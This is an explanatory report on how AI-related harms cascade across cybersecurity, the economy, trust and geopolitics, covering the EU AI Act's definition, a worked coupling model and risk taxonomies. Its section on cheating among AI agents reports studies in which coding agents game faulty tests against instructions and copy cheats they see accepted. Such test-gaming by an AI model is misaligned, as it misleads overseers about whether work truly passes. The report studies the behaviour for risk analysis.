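# Cascading Systemic Risks from AI and Proposals for Risk Observatories

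## Systemic risk, cascades and related terms

Systemic risk is the risk of damage to a whole system, such as an economy or a political order, and not only to individual people or firms within it. Artificial intelligence can add to that risk, for example when attackers use it to break into computer networks or employers use it to do work that people used to do. Such harms begin in one of four domains: cybersecurity, the economy, relations between states, and social and political life. A cascade is a sequence in which harm in one domain causes or worsens harm in another. For instance, a cyberattack that halts a payment system costs shops and workers their income, and people who have lost income may also lose trust in the government that failed to protect them.

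Most of the vocabulary for cascading systemic risks comes from the study of banks and ecosystems and predates concern about AI. Some of the terms changed meaning when they were applied to AI.

### Systemic risk in banking

Suppose bank A owes bank B 10 million euros, and B has 8 million in capital to absorb losses. If A fails and repays nothing, B becomes insolvent too, and B's lenders then face losses of their own. Depositors who cannot tell which banks are exposed may also withdraw their money from sound ones.

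*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the history of the idea of systemic risk. Economists who studied the bank runs of the 1930s documented local failures that spread across the financial system. The term became established in the financial literature in the 1980s and 1990s, entered policy with a 1990 report for the central banks of the Group of Ten countries, and became firmly part of EU financial law after the 2008 crash. Among the definitions the paper collects, Kaufman and Scott's covers "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", however the breakdown comes about, while Schwarcz's requires that one event set off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

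AI resembles banking in that many organisations depend on a few suppliers and on one another. But it is harder to inspect than banking, where a supervisor can add up what banks owe one another. Hacker and colleagues describe AI systems as opaque, full of feedback loops, and able to produce risks that the usual financial controls would miss.

### The definition in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives "systemic risk" a legal definition for AI. Article 3(65), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions. First, the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Second, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either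 the model's reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the firms that build products on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that the European Commission can change. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice lists the ones to consider first. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 3(65), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become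 enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler interprets these as the start of active enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Act's recitals guide its interpretation but impose no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page describes systemic risk more broadly, with examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. The recital's final example is an event that sets off "a chain reaction" reaching "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", which is close to a cascade. Article 3(65), by contrast, describes how a risk passes from a model down into the products that contain it. The definition does not separately address harm that spreads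 from one domain to another, such as from payments into politics.

### A broader account

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and identified four dimensions. The first is scale and scope, meaning that the harm reaches a large part of a system. The second is that harm can be collective, exceeding the sum of what individuals suffer. If fabricated material becomes so common that courts can no longer rely on evidence, the loss is greater than the total harm to the people wronged by each fabrication. The third is that harm may be irreversible, since correcting a model does not restore the jobs or loans that people were wrongly denied for years. The fourth is complexity, by which they mean that the parts of a system interact so much that nobody can fully predict where a failure will spread.

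They then name four levels at which AI can give rise to systemic risk:

- A single model, when so many services adopt it that one fault reaches them all. A biased language model could distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- Several models, when similar training data or design makes them fail in step. Financial firms whose models react alike could all sell at once and deepen a market's fall.
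- A model joined to a platform, when the platform multiplies what the model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which generated sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale.
- A model built into an institution, such as a police force whose software learns from biased records and sends patrols accordingly, so that the old pattern hardens.

The levels sort risks by a model's position. No level specifically covers harm that spreads from one domain to another, although the complexity dimension could include it.

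Hacker and colleagues' disagreement with the AI Act is mostly about the word "specific" in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk. If "risk" there means a broad category, such as help with cyberattacks, hardly anything qualifies, because older models give such help too. If a risk qualifies whenever the most advanced models have the relevant capability, even if other models share it, a great deal qualifies, including plain text generation, but the AI Office's guidelines weigh against this reading. The remaining reading is one of degree, in which a risk is specific to the most advanced models when its probability and severity, taken together, are markedly higher in them. Hacker and colleagues accept this as the best interpretation of the law. It fits the Act's own definition of risk, and under Recital 110 systemic risk rises with capability.

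Hacker and colleagues object to limiting systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models, because this excludes any danger that is equally great in older ones, however serious. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence, are one example. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison that found a rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, both long since superseded. A problem that shrinks as models improve is hard to call specific to the best ones, unless their errors are so much more convincing that they do more harm. A model can also lose its classification because a rival released a better one, even though hospitals and banks still use it as before. Hacker and colleagues also see no reason why a risk to democratic debate should have to affect the market to count. They prefer the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms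 with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess listed kinds of risk, including risks to elections and public health, regardless of how advanced the platform is.

The criticism is conceptually sound. In finance, systemic risk depends on how institutions connect, and a modest model embedded in a payment network could matter more than a highly capable one that few people use. The criticism is weaker as an argument about whom to regulate. Hacker and colleagues concede that a legislator may reasonably confine heavy duties to the largest developers, to spare small firms or to make clear who is covered. They ask that the law state such limits openly and not write them into the definition of systemic risk.

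Their own framework has the opposite fault. They test it on large-scale discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and classify all three as systemic. It excludes isolated errors, such as ChatGPT's false statement connecting a Norwegian man to child murder. They set no threshold for how large or how irreversible a harm must be, so anyone deciding what to monitor would still have to set one.

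### Cascades, common causes, loops and polycrises

When several things go wrong at about the same time, a cascade may be the cause. *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024), a guide from the Cascade Institute in Canada, gives an example in which oil prices jump, farmers cannot afford to plant or harvest, and food runs short. The severity of the shortage depends on coupling, which is how strongly a change in one domain changes another. For example, farmers who have already stored a season's fuel are loosely coupled to the oil market.

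A common-cause failure looks like a cascade, but the parts fail together because they all depend on the same thing, and none causes another to fail. For example, if a hospital, a bank and a tax office all run on one AI model, a faulty update could stop all three on the same morning. Kaufman and Scott proposed recognising systemic risk by correlation, meaning that most parts of a system move together, but correlation appears in both cases and cannot distinguish them. The two also need different remedies. Reserves that let the hospital keep working while the bank is down would stop a cascade between them, but protecting against the faulty update would require a second supplier.

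Real events can combine a common cause with a cascade. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes how, before the 2008 crash, large financial institutions held the same opaque securities, which rested on overvalued housing. This shared exposure was a potential common cause of failure. It also linked the institutions' balance sheets, so defaults could spread from one to another.

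A feedback loop is a chain of effects that returns to its starting point. It may reinforce the first change, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and the overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse. It may also damp the change. For example, when shares become too expensive, investors sell and the price comes back down. Unlike a cascade, which can stop on its own, a reinforcing loop continues until something breaks it.

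"Polycrisis" is the widest of these terms and the most disputed. It means crises in several systems that are causally entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. The standard example combines Covid-19, Russia's war on Ukraine and climate change. The pandemic disrupted supply chains, and the war then hit food and energy markets already under strain. A polycrisis is harm already under way, in practice across three or more systems, whereas systemic risk is the possibility of harm, usually starting in one or two. Critics reply that crises have always overlapped and need no new word. Lawrence and colleagues agree that crises have overlapped before, and count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the crash of 2008–09 as earlier polycrises, but they argue that far denser trade, travel and communication make the present one different. They mention AI only briefly, as a force remaking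 the world's information system with "unclear but likely unprecedented implications".

### Stress, trigger and crisis

The most useful part of that work is a model of how a single system enters a crisis. A stress is a slow pressure that weakens the system over years or decades. A trigger is a sudden event, and a crisis is the unstable and harmful state that follows when the two meet. In the guide's example, months of drought are the stress, a lightning strike is the trigger and the forest fire is the crisis. Lawrence and colleagues write the relation as stress *times* trigger to show that both are necessary, not as a formula for calculation. Lightning doesn't start a large fire in a wet forest, and a dry forest can stand for a long time until something ignites it.

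They picture the system as a ball in a basin. Small shocks move the ball, and damping feedback, represented by the basin's slope, rolls it back. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a shock that the system would once have absorbed now sends the ball over the rim. This starts a crisis, which lasts until the ball settles in its old basin or a new one. If it returns to the old basin and that basin is still shallow, another crisis is likely.

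In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses were the growing trade in housing-backed securities and the increasingly close ties between the institutions that held them. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which was followed by a wave of defaults. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing large commercial banks, cutting interest rates and injecting money into the economy. The economy then settled into a new state of weak growth and very low interest rates that lasted until the pandemic.

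A new basin can be harmful. Lawrence and colleagues point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for centuries but were not crises by their definition, because they were stable. The same would be true of a durable dictatorship. Anyone who watches only for upheaval could miss a harm that develops gradually and then persists.

The model implies that warnings are better based on stresses, which change slowly enough to measure, than on triggers, which are plentiful, local and close to unpredictable. In the case of AI, years of job losses might be a stress and an attack on a payment system a trigger, and the job losses would be much easier to see coming. But the model is more useful for explaining crises than for forecasting them. A shock counts as a trigger only if a crisis follows, so triggers can be identified only afterwards. By the guide's own account, no analysis of stresses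 has yet predicted exactly when and where a system would tip.

The proposed AI risk observatory would be a standing body that gathers and interprets data on AI's effects in several domains and reports to decision-makers. It would not regulate, so governments, central banks and companies would remain responsible for acting on its warnings.

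## How harm spreads from one domain to another

Harm can spread through at least five mechanisms: shared dependence on a few models or suppliers, contagion between connected systems, reinforcing feedback, the loss of reserves and skills that would have absorbed a shock, and official responses that do harm elsewhere. These mechanisms overlap, and a single event can involve all of them.

### Five mechanisms in one invented attack

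In a hypothetical case, a payments provider handles card purchases and wages for half the firms in a medium-sized country. An attacker uses an AI model to find an unknown flaw in the provider's software and write code that exploits it. On a Friday, the provider's engineers notice the intrusion and take their systems offline to contain it.

If half a country's firms use the same payment provider, one fault there can stop card payments at all of them at once. This is a common-cause failure. Choosing that provider makes sense for each firm, because a large provider can afford better security than a shop or a small bank can. But each firm that joins increases the number that would fail together, and no single firm can see the total. AI can add a less visible shared dependence. If competing providers write and check their software with the same AI model, their systems may contain similar flaws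 that the model introduced or missed, and a shop that uses two providers would have less protection than its owner thinks. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) compares uniform systems to a field planted with one crop, which may resist some pests completely and lose everything to others.

By Monday the harm has reached firms that never used the provider. A wholesaler with a different provider receives no payments from the shops it supplies, so it pays its drivers late, and the drivers fall behind on their rent. This is contagion by interruption, in which something necessary stops arriving. Contagion can also carry something harmful, as when malware moves from one computer to the next. Lawrence and colleagues include both in their account of how crises spread. A defence against one can cause the other. The provider's engineers went offline to stop the malware, and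 that stopped the payments too. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) examines a real attack that forced a technology supplier to US banks offline for several days. Banks that did not use the supplier ran short of incoming money and had to borrow or draw on reserves. *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) uses a model of the US payments network to estimate that an attack on one of the five most active banks would impair 31 percent of the network on average.

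The harm becomes self-reinforcing when banks that receive less money hold back their own payments as a precaution. Other banks then receive less and have a reason to hold back too. In Eisenbach and colleagues' model, this hoarding could stop payments worth more than 2.5 times daily GDP.

Depositors could create a second loop if queues for cash frightened other people into joining them, but there is less evidence for this. The International Monetary Fund, in an analysis reported by Silicon Republic, found that no significant bank run had yet followed a cyberattack, though smaller US banks had modest withdrawals that continued for a while after attacks.

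The slowest loop passes through politics. Workers who miss two paydays blame the government for letting so much depend on one firm. Ministers under pressure accuse a rival state of the attack and retaliate, and hackers working for that state attack again.

How far the harm spreads depends on which reserves and skills the country gave up beforehand. Ten years earlier, the provider employed clerks who could settle urgent payments by hand, and shops kept enough cash for a few days. Then AI took over the clerks' work, the provider let them go, and their written procedures went out of date. Nobody noticed the loss because nothing had failed, but losing such reserves and skills makes every later shock spread further. In the real attack, the banks' and the supplier's continuity plans cut the disruption to payments by more than half, although the banks' fallback was slow and largely manual. Security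 spending does not necessarily replace such reserves. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) describes a trade-off between a bank's protection against attacks and its resilience once an attack succeeds.

Finally, the government orders banks to move their customers to the one other large provider. This restores payments within days but leaves the whole country dependent on a single firm. The government also imposes sanctions on the state that it blames, and imported fuel becomes more expensive. Lawrence and colleagues give two real examples of official responses that did harm elsewhere. Heavy government spending during the pandemic set off inflation, and the sanctions on Russia, together with the invasion that prompted them, set off crises in energy and food. This harm doesn't mean that either response was a mistake, since doing less would also have caused harm.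 Officials can also stop a cascade. In the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, the Federal Reserve kept its payment system open into the evening, which helped banks avoid passing on their shortage.

### A model with four couplings

The political loop in the invented case is simple enough to calculate. Let s be the initial shock, x the total harm in each domain, and A a table of couplings. Each entry in A gives the harm that one unit of harm in one domain causes in another. Then

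x = s + Ax

Total harm (x) is the initial shock (s) plus the harm that other domains pass on (Ax), so x = s + Ax. Because x appears on both sides, the equation also counts the harm caused by that passed-on harm, and so on. The solution is x = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>s, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

The economist Wassily Leontief used equations of this form to work out how much every industry must produce to meet a given demand. According to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), Haimes and Jiang adapted them to infrastructure in 2001. In their version, x is a system's "inoperability", which ranges from 0 if it works normally to 1 if it has failed completely. *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) gives the same model as a step that multiplies the current state by A and adds the outside shock, repeated until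 the numbers settle.

Dietzenbacher and Miller objected that the infrastructure version needs no new framework, because it is Leontief's model with losses expressed as a share of normal output. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) sets out the algebra, which supports their objection. The bigger difficulty for AI risk is a lack of data. Economists can estimate Leontief's couplings from records of what industries buy from one another, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how much distrust a lost wage produces. The couplings below are therefore invented, and x is an index of harm that can exceed 1.

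Suppose the coupling from cybersecurity to the economy is 0.5, from the economy to trust 0.4, from trust to geopolitics 0.3, and from geopolitics back to cybersecurity 0.5. A cyber shock of 1 then causes economic harm of 0.5, which reduces trust by 0.2. That loss of trust causes geopolitical harm of 0.06, which causes a further cyber shock of 0.03. This last figure is the loop gain, the share of the original shock that returns after one circuit, and it equals the product of the four couplings.

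Harm in the first circuit totals 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 1.76. Each later circuit does 3% as much harm as the one before it, so the total across all circuits is 1.76 / (1 − 0.03), or about 1.81.

| Domain | Harm with the original couplings | Harm with every coupling doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.03 | 1.92 |
| Economy | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 1.54 |
| Geopolitics | 0.06 | 0.92 |
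| Total (before rounding) | 1.81 | 6.31 |

The loop has four links, so doubling every coupling multiplies the loop gain by 16, to 0.48. Total harm rises from 1.81 to 6.31. Feedback contributes 3.03 of the new total, nearly half. It contributed only 0.05 with the original couplings, so a forecast that ignored it would have been almost as accurate.

Beyond that the total climbs steeply. Couplings 2.3 times as strong as the original ones give a gain of 0.84 and a total of about 24.5. At roughly 2.4 times the gain reaches 1, so each circuit returns as much harm as it began with and the total grows without limit. If the gain is higher still, the formula gives negative harm, which is meaningless. In general, the answer is stable only if multiplying repeatedly by A shrinks any shock towards zero. For a single loop this means a gain below 1. When two reinforcing loops run through the same domain,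 their gains add up, so two loops that are each stable with a gain of 0.6 would be unstable together.

Halving any one of the doubled couplings in the model cuts the gain from 0.48 to 0.24, but the effect on total harm depends on which coupling is halved. When the shock starts with a cyberattack, halving the coupling from cybersecurity to the economy reduces total harm from 6.31 to 2.82. Halving the coupling from geopolitics back to cybersecurity reduces it only to 4.32, because the shock has already spread through the other domains at full strength before reaching that point. This suggests that backup payment systems would limit the harm from a cyberattack more than an equal improvement at the far end of the loop.

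All five mechanisms fit into the equation. Shared dependence puts a large shock into s, often in several places at once. Contagion is an entry in A, and a feedback loop is a chain of entries that leads back to its starting point. Losing reserves and skills raises the couplings, and an official response can lower them or create new ones.

The model leaves out thresholds, so doubling a shock always doubles the harm. In reality, an hour without card payments is a nuisance, but two weeks could bankrupt every firm that runs out of cash before payments resume. Thresholds also make damage hard to undo. In the repeated-step version of the model, harm dies away once the shock ends, but Lawrence and colleagues point out that a complex system that has shifted to a new state often cannot return to the old one.

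The model also omits delays. A cyberattack reaches shop tills within minutes, whereas distrust may take years to change foreign policy. Because the model gives the total harm but not how long it takes to build up, a result of 6.31 could describe an emergency that unfolds within a month or harm spread over fifteen years, which would leave time to break the loop.

The model also leaves out adaptation. After one outage, shops might sign up with a second provider and attackers might look for a new flaw, and both would change the couplings. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* recommends larger economic models when effects are nonlinear or users can switch between services. Such models need even more data, and they would not settle how to add a lost wage to a loss of trust. The total of 6.31 adds them as if both were measured in the same unit.

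### Local votes as damping feedback

Adaptation can also counteract the original change. The model represents this as a damping loop, which has a negative gain. With a gain of −0.5, a disturbance of 1 settles at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

The expansion of AI data centres in the United States has produced feedback of this kind. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and backed restrictions or bans in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. Voters worried about noise, land use, and demand for water and electricity. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also found anger about utility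 costs and pollution. In this loop, more data centres place greater burdens on local people, who organise against them, and fewer new data centres then receive permits.

It is less certain that opposition reduces construction. Some of the measures were only advisory, and a developer that one town turns away may build in the next. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), reported only that the results were complicating the industry's expansion plans. The feedback also came late, since Ohio already had more than 200 data centres operating. It may grow stronger because the issue has moved into state politics. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that in Texas, the newly elected senator James Talarico has called for an end to a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to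 cost almost $3.3 billion. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could meet.

This damping worked because residents could see a cost and could influence it by voting. Many of the couplings in the invented case meet neither condition. For example, hardly anyone would notice that half the country's shops relied on one payments provider until it failed.

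### Cheating among AI agents

Harm can also spread through connected AI systems. Companies increasingly run AI agents, programs that plan and act with little human direction, in teams that read and build on one another's work. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies 17 risks of such systems in seven categories. Several of these risks resemble the mechanisms above. Strongly coupled agents rely on one another so much that they pass errors along. Herding agents converge on the same harmful behaviour. A group of agents can also behave unsafely because of how they interact, even if each agent is safe by itself.

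The longest chain of events in the study spreads from administration into politics. A welfare agency's AI agent wrongly marks an applicant as high-risk. Agents in other departments receive the mark, reach the same conclusion because they use similar data, and treat the agreement as confirmation. Officials then investigate similar applicants more often and help them less. Some stop applying, the system interprets the drop in applications as a fall in need, and the government cuts the budget. People who have been through this lose trust in the state and avoid or resist it. Parts of the chain have precedents, such as SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods and that left residents feeling like second-class citizens. The complete sequence is a projection from such cases, and its agents are more autonomous than the systems that caused harm in them.

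*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measures how misconduct passes from one agent to another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and analysis of each beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

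Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

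For the model that Vaid used most, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44 to 96 percent, and three raised it to 100 percent. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 9 percent with no accepted cheats, 86 percent with one and 94 percent with three. A linear coupling fits these numbers badly because the first cheat accounts for nearly all of the increase.

Catching cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Early warnings worked much better. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it did.

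Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. No submission carried an "accepted" mark. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

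These results are directly relevant to companies that run many copies of one model on shared code. They are a much weaker guide to society, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem that honest work could not pass. However, The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a study in which cheating arose unprompted and spread through a shared library of accepted work.

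The agents were also far more alike than people are. One model supplied about four-fifths of them, including all those in the networks. When Vaid showed a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, an example of cheating that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed population might therefore slow the spread considerably, but Vaid did not test one in the networks. Vaid compares the results with research on people, who break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval, but no people took part. The agents also could not lose a job or a reputation for cheating, or refuse to work with an agent that cheated.

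Even if people did behave like these agents, the experiments would help explain only the initial shock. If agents maintained the invented provider's software, one accepted shortcut could spread through the code and leave it open to attack, making an outage more likely or larger. No experiment with coding agents can show how strongly that outage would then affect jobs, trust or relations between states.

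## How taxonomies of systemic AI risk are built

Researchers who want to estimate how one harm affects another first need a list of harms. Most of these lists are taxonomies, which sort their entries into categories. Whoever makes a taxonomy has to decide what counts as a risk, where to get the entries, what to sort them by, and how to check that two people would sort them the same way. These choices determine whether an attack on a payments provider counts as one risk, several or none.

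### What counts as a risk

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) define risk very broadly, as any possible "unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. They still discarded 87 entries that did not fit, such as one that mentioned regulation without explaining how regulation was a risk.

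Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) set a higher threshold for systemic risk in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They adopt the AI Act's definition and interpret it as covering large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. Under this reading, a harm is systemic if it is large enough, even if it doesn't spread, which differs from how the term is used in finance.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) considers only catastrophes, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A payments outage in one medium-sized country would not qualify unless it led to harm on that scale.

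### From 1,781 documents to 13 categories

Uuk and colleagues took the entries in their taxonomy from academic literature. In May 2024 they tested two ways of searching three databases. One search paired "artificial intelligence" with separate words such as "societal" and "harm". The other required fixed phrases such as "systemic risk" or "societal harm". In the samples they checked, 13.4 percent of results from the separate words and 24.8 percent of results from the fixed phrases were relevant, so they chose the phrases. None of the phrases refers to cascades or contagion, so the search could miss a paper that described a cascade without using one of them. Uuk and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked important terms.

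The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers each screened every title and abstract, settled disagreements by discussion and kept 112. A closer check left 86. The team then skimmed these, noted the risks and their causes, and grouped them.

The 13 resulting categories are control (AI acting against human interests), democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Democracy includes trust in public institutions, and security includes cyber warfare and geopolitical instability. A separate list gives 50 sources of risk, or factors that cause or contribute to harm. They include dependence on a few providers, terrorist access and the difficulty of noticing slow harm.

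The 13 categories are of different kinds. Mass unemployment is a harm, weak governance is a reason harms go unchecked, and irreversibility is a property that almost any harm could have. Some of the 50 sources of risk are paired with a consequence, such as automation with job losses, but no table connects the sources to the categories.

Uuk and colleagues call their work purely descriptive. They recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible, and they listed the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking them. A category's presence in the table therefore shows that academics have discussed the risk, but not how likely it is. This applies equally to instability in the financial system and to AI systems capable of suffering.

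They also called the taxonomy a first version and promised a more thorough reading of the documents. No revised version seems to have appeared by December 2026. The review *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (July 2026) still includes their taxonomy in its comparison.

### Sorting by cause, domain or pathway

Slattery and colleagues built the MIT repository from other people's taxonomies. They first found 43 suitable documents and later added 31 that experts recommended. The latest additions, in December 2025, were nine frameworks and about 200 entries (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The database now holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Because the team copied entries as they appeared in the source documents, the same risk can appear many times.

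Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by trying to fit them into an existing taxonomy, changing the taxonomy where entries did not fit, and repeating the process. For types of harm, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. They added categories for unsafe AI systems, security flaws and competition between developers because many entries on these topics did not fit. They acknowledge that this method is quick but that the starting taxonomy influences the result.

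They ended up with two taxonomies, because some of their source documents classified causes and others classified harms, and the two would not combine. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
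- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains contain 24 subdomains. A risk can belong to several, but the coders put each entry in the most relevant one. This makes entries easy to count but hides overlaps through which harm might spread.

Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of giving it one category:

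- *Intent*: whether someone meant to cause harm.
- *Competency*: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- *Entity*: whether a human, an AI or both caused it.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent acts or several interact.
- *Linearity*: whether harm follows a direct path or arises from feedback and interacting failures.
- *Reach*: whether it stays with those involved or spills over to others.
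- *Order*: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect.

Chin applies these to six risks and draws a pathway for each, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that can attack computer systems, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains and international conflict. Unlike a category, a pathway shows where people can intervene. Developers can restrict the model, defenders can strengthen their systems, and governments can limit the damage. The format is less suited to slow harms such as environmental damage, which Chin notes builds up without a single triggering event.

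In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) argues that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse neglects the conditions that make both more likely. Kilian calls the resulting dangers structural risks and divides them into three groups. In the first, social conditions come first, as when competition leads a company to release a model before testing it properly. In the second, the AI comes first, as when social media algorithms contribute to political polarisation. The third consists of harmful feedback loops, such as distrust over autonomous weapons that leads rivals to automate further. Kilian concedes that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem.

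Few taxonomies give links between risks their own category. Kilian has one for loops, and Darius and colleagues, who cover only systems of interacting AI, have one for risks that do no harm by themselves but combine simple risks into larger ones or pass them on.

The EU's Code of Practice has the shortest list. Hacker and colleagues report that it names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The negotiations included a dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give other societal harms equal weight. The final list mostly covers extreme dangers, and fundamental rights barely feature outside manipulation, but according to Chin, the Code does include "compounding or cascading" among the features that should inform the choice of risks.

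### Whether two people would sort alike

If two people put the same entry in different categories, the number of entries in each category means little. The usual check is to have them sort the same entries separately and compare the results. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who both favour one common category will often agree by chance. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

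κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of entries on which they agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Before screening articles for the repository, two reviewers tested their criteria on 23 of them and agreed on 21, or 91 percent. If each had rejected 90 percent of the articles, they would be expected to agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.5.

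That exercise concerned which articles to include. To sort the risks, one person coded each entry and consulted the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether other people would sort the risks the same way. Even one person's ratings can be inconsistent. For example, Chin rates the competency dimension of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the main discussion but "competent" in the summary table.

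### The payments attack under each scheme

The table sorts the invented attack on the payments provider by each scheme's published definitions. Other readers might place some parts differently.

| Scheme | The attack itself | The rest of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Security | Economy (missed wages), democracy (lost trust), security again (retaliation) |
| MIT Domain Taxonomy | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Employment (the clerks' lost jobs); no clear place for lost trust or sanctions |
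| MIT Causal Taxonomy | Human, intentional, after deployment | Human, unintentional, after deployment (banks that hold back payments) |
| Chin | Cyber offence: linear, confined to those involved, first-order | Non-linear, spilling over to others, second-order |
| Kilian | AI system cause | Structural cause (reliance on one provider), feedback loops (hoarding, retaliation) |
| Code of Practice | Cyber offence | No category |

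The schemes agree fairly well about the attack and much less about what follows. Even the attack has two plausible places in the MIT repository. Someone classifying it by the attacker's role would record an intentional human act. If an AI coding tool introduced the flaw, they could instead file the case under security vulnerabilities, with an AI as the unintentional cause. These are also the two most common combinations in the supplement to the preprint *The AI risk repository* (2024), where intentional human acts after deployment make up 18 percent of all entries and unintentional AI acts after deployment make up 14 percent.

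Chin's scores for cyber offence contradict Chin's own pathway, which includes supply-chain disruption and international conflict. Both reach people who had nothing to do with the attack, and international conflict is a consequence of earlier harm. The scores matter in practice because Chin uses them to choose remedies. Linear risks call for traditional risk management, and non-linear ones call for methods that examine how the parts of a system interact. A supervisor who relied on the "linear" label might inspect the provider's defences without asking how banks would react to missing payments.

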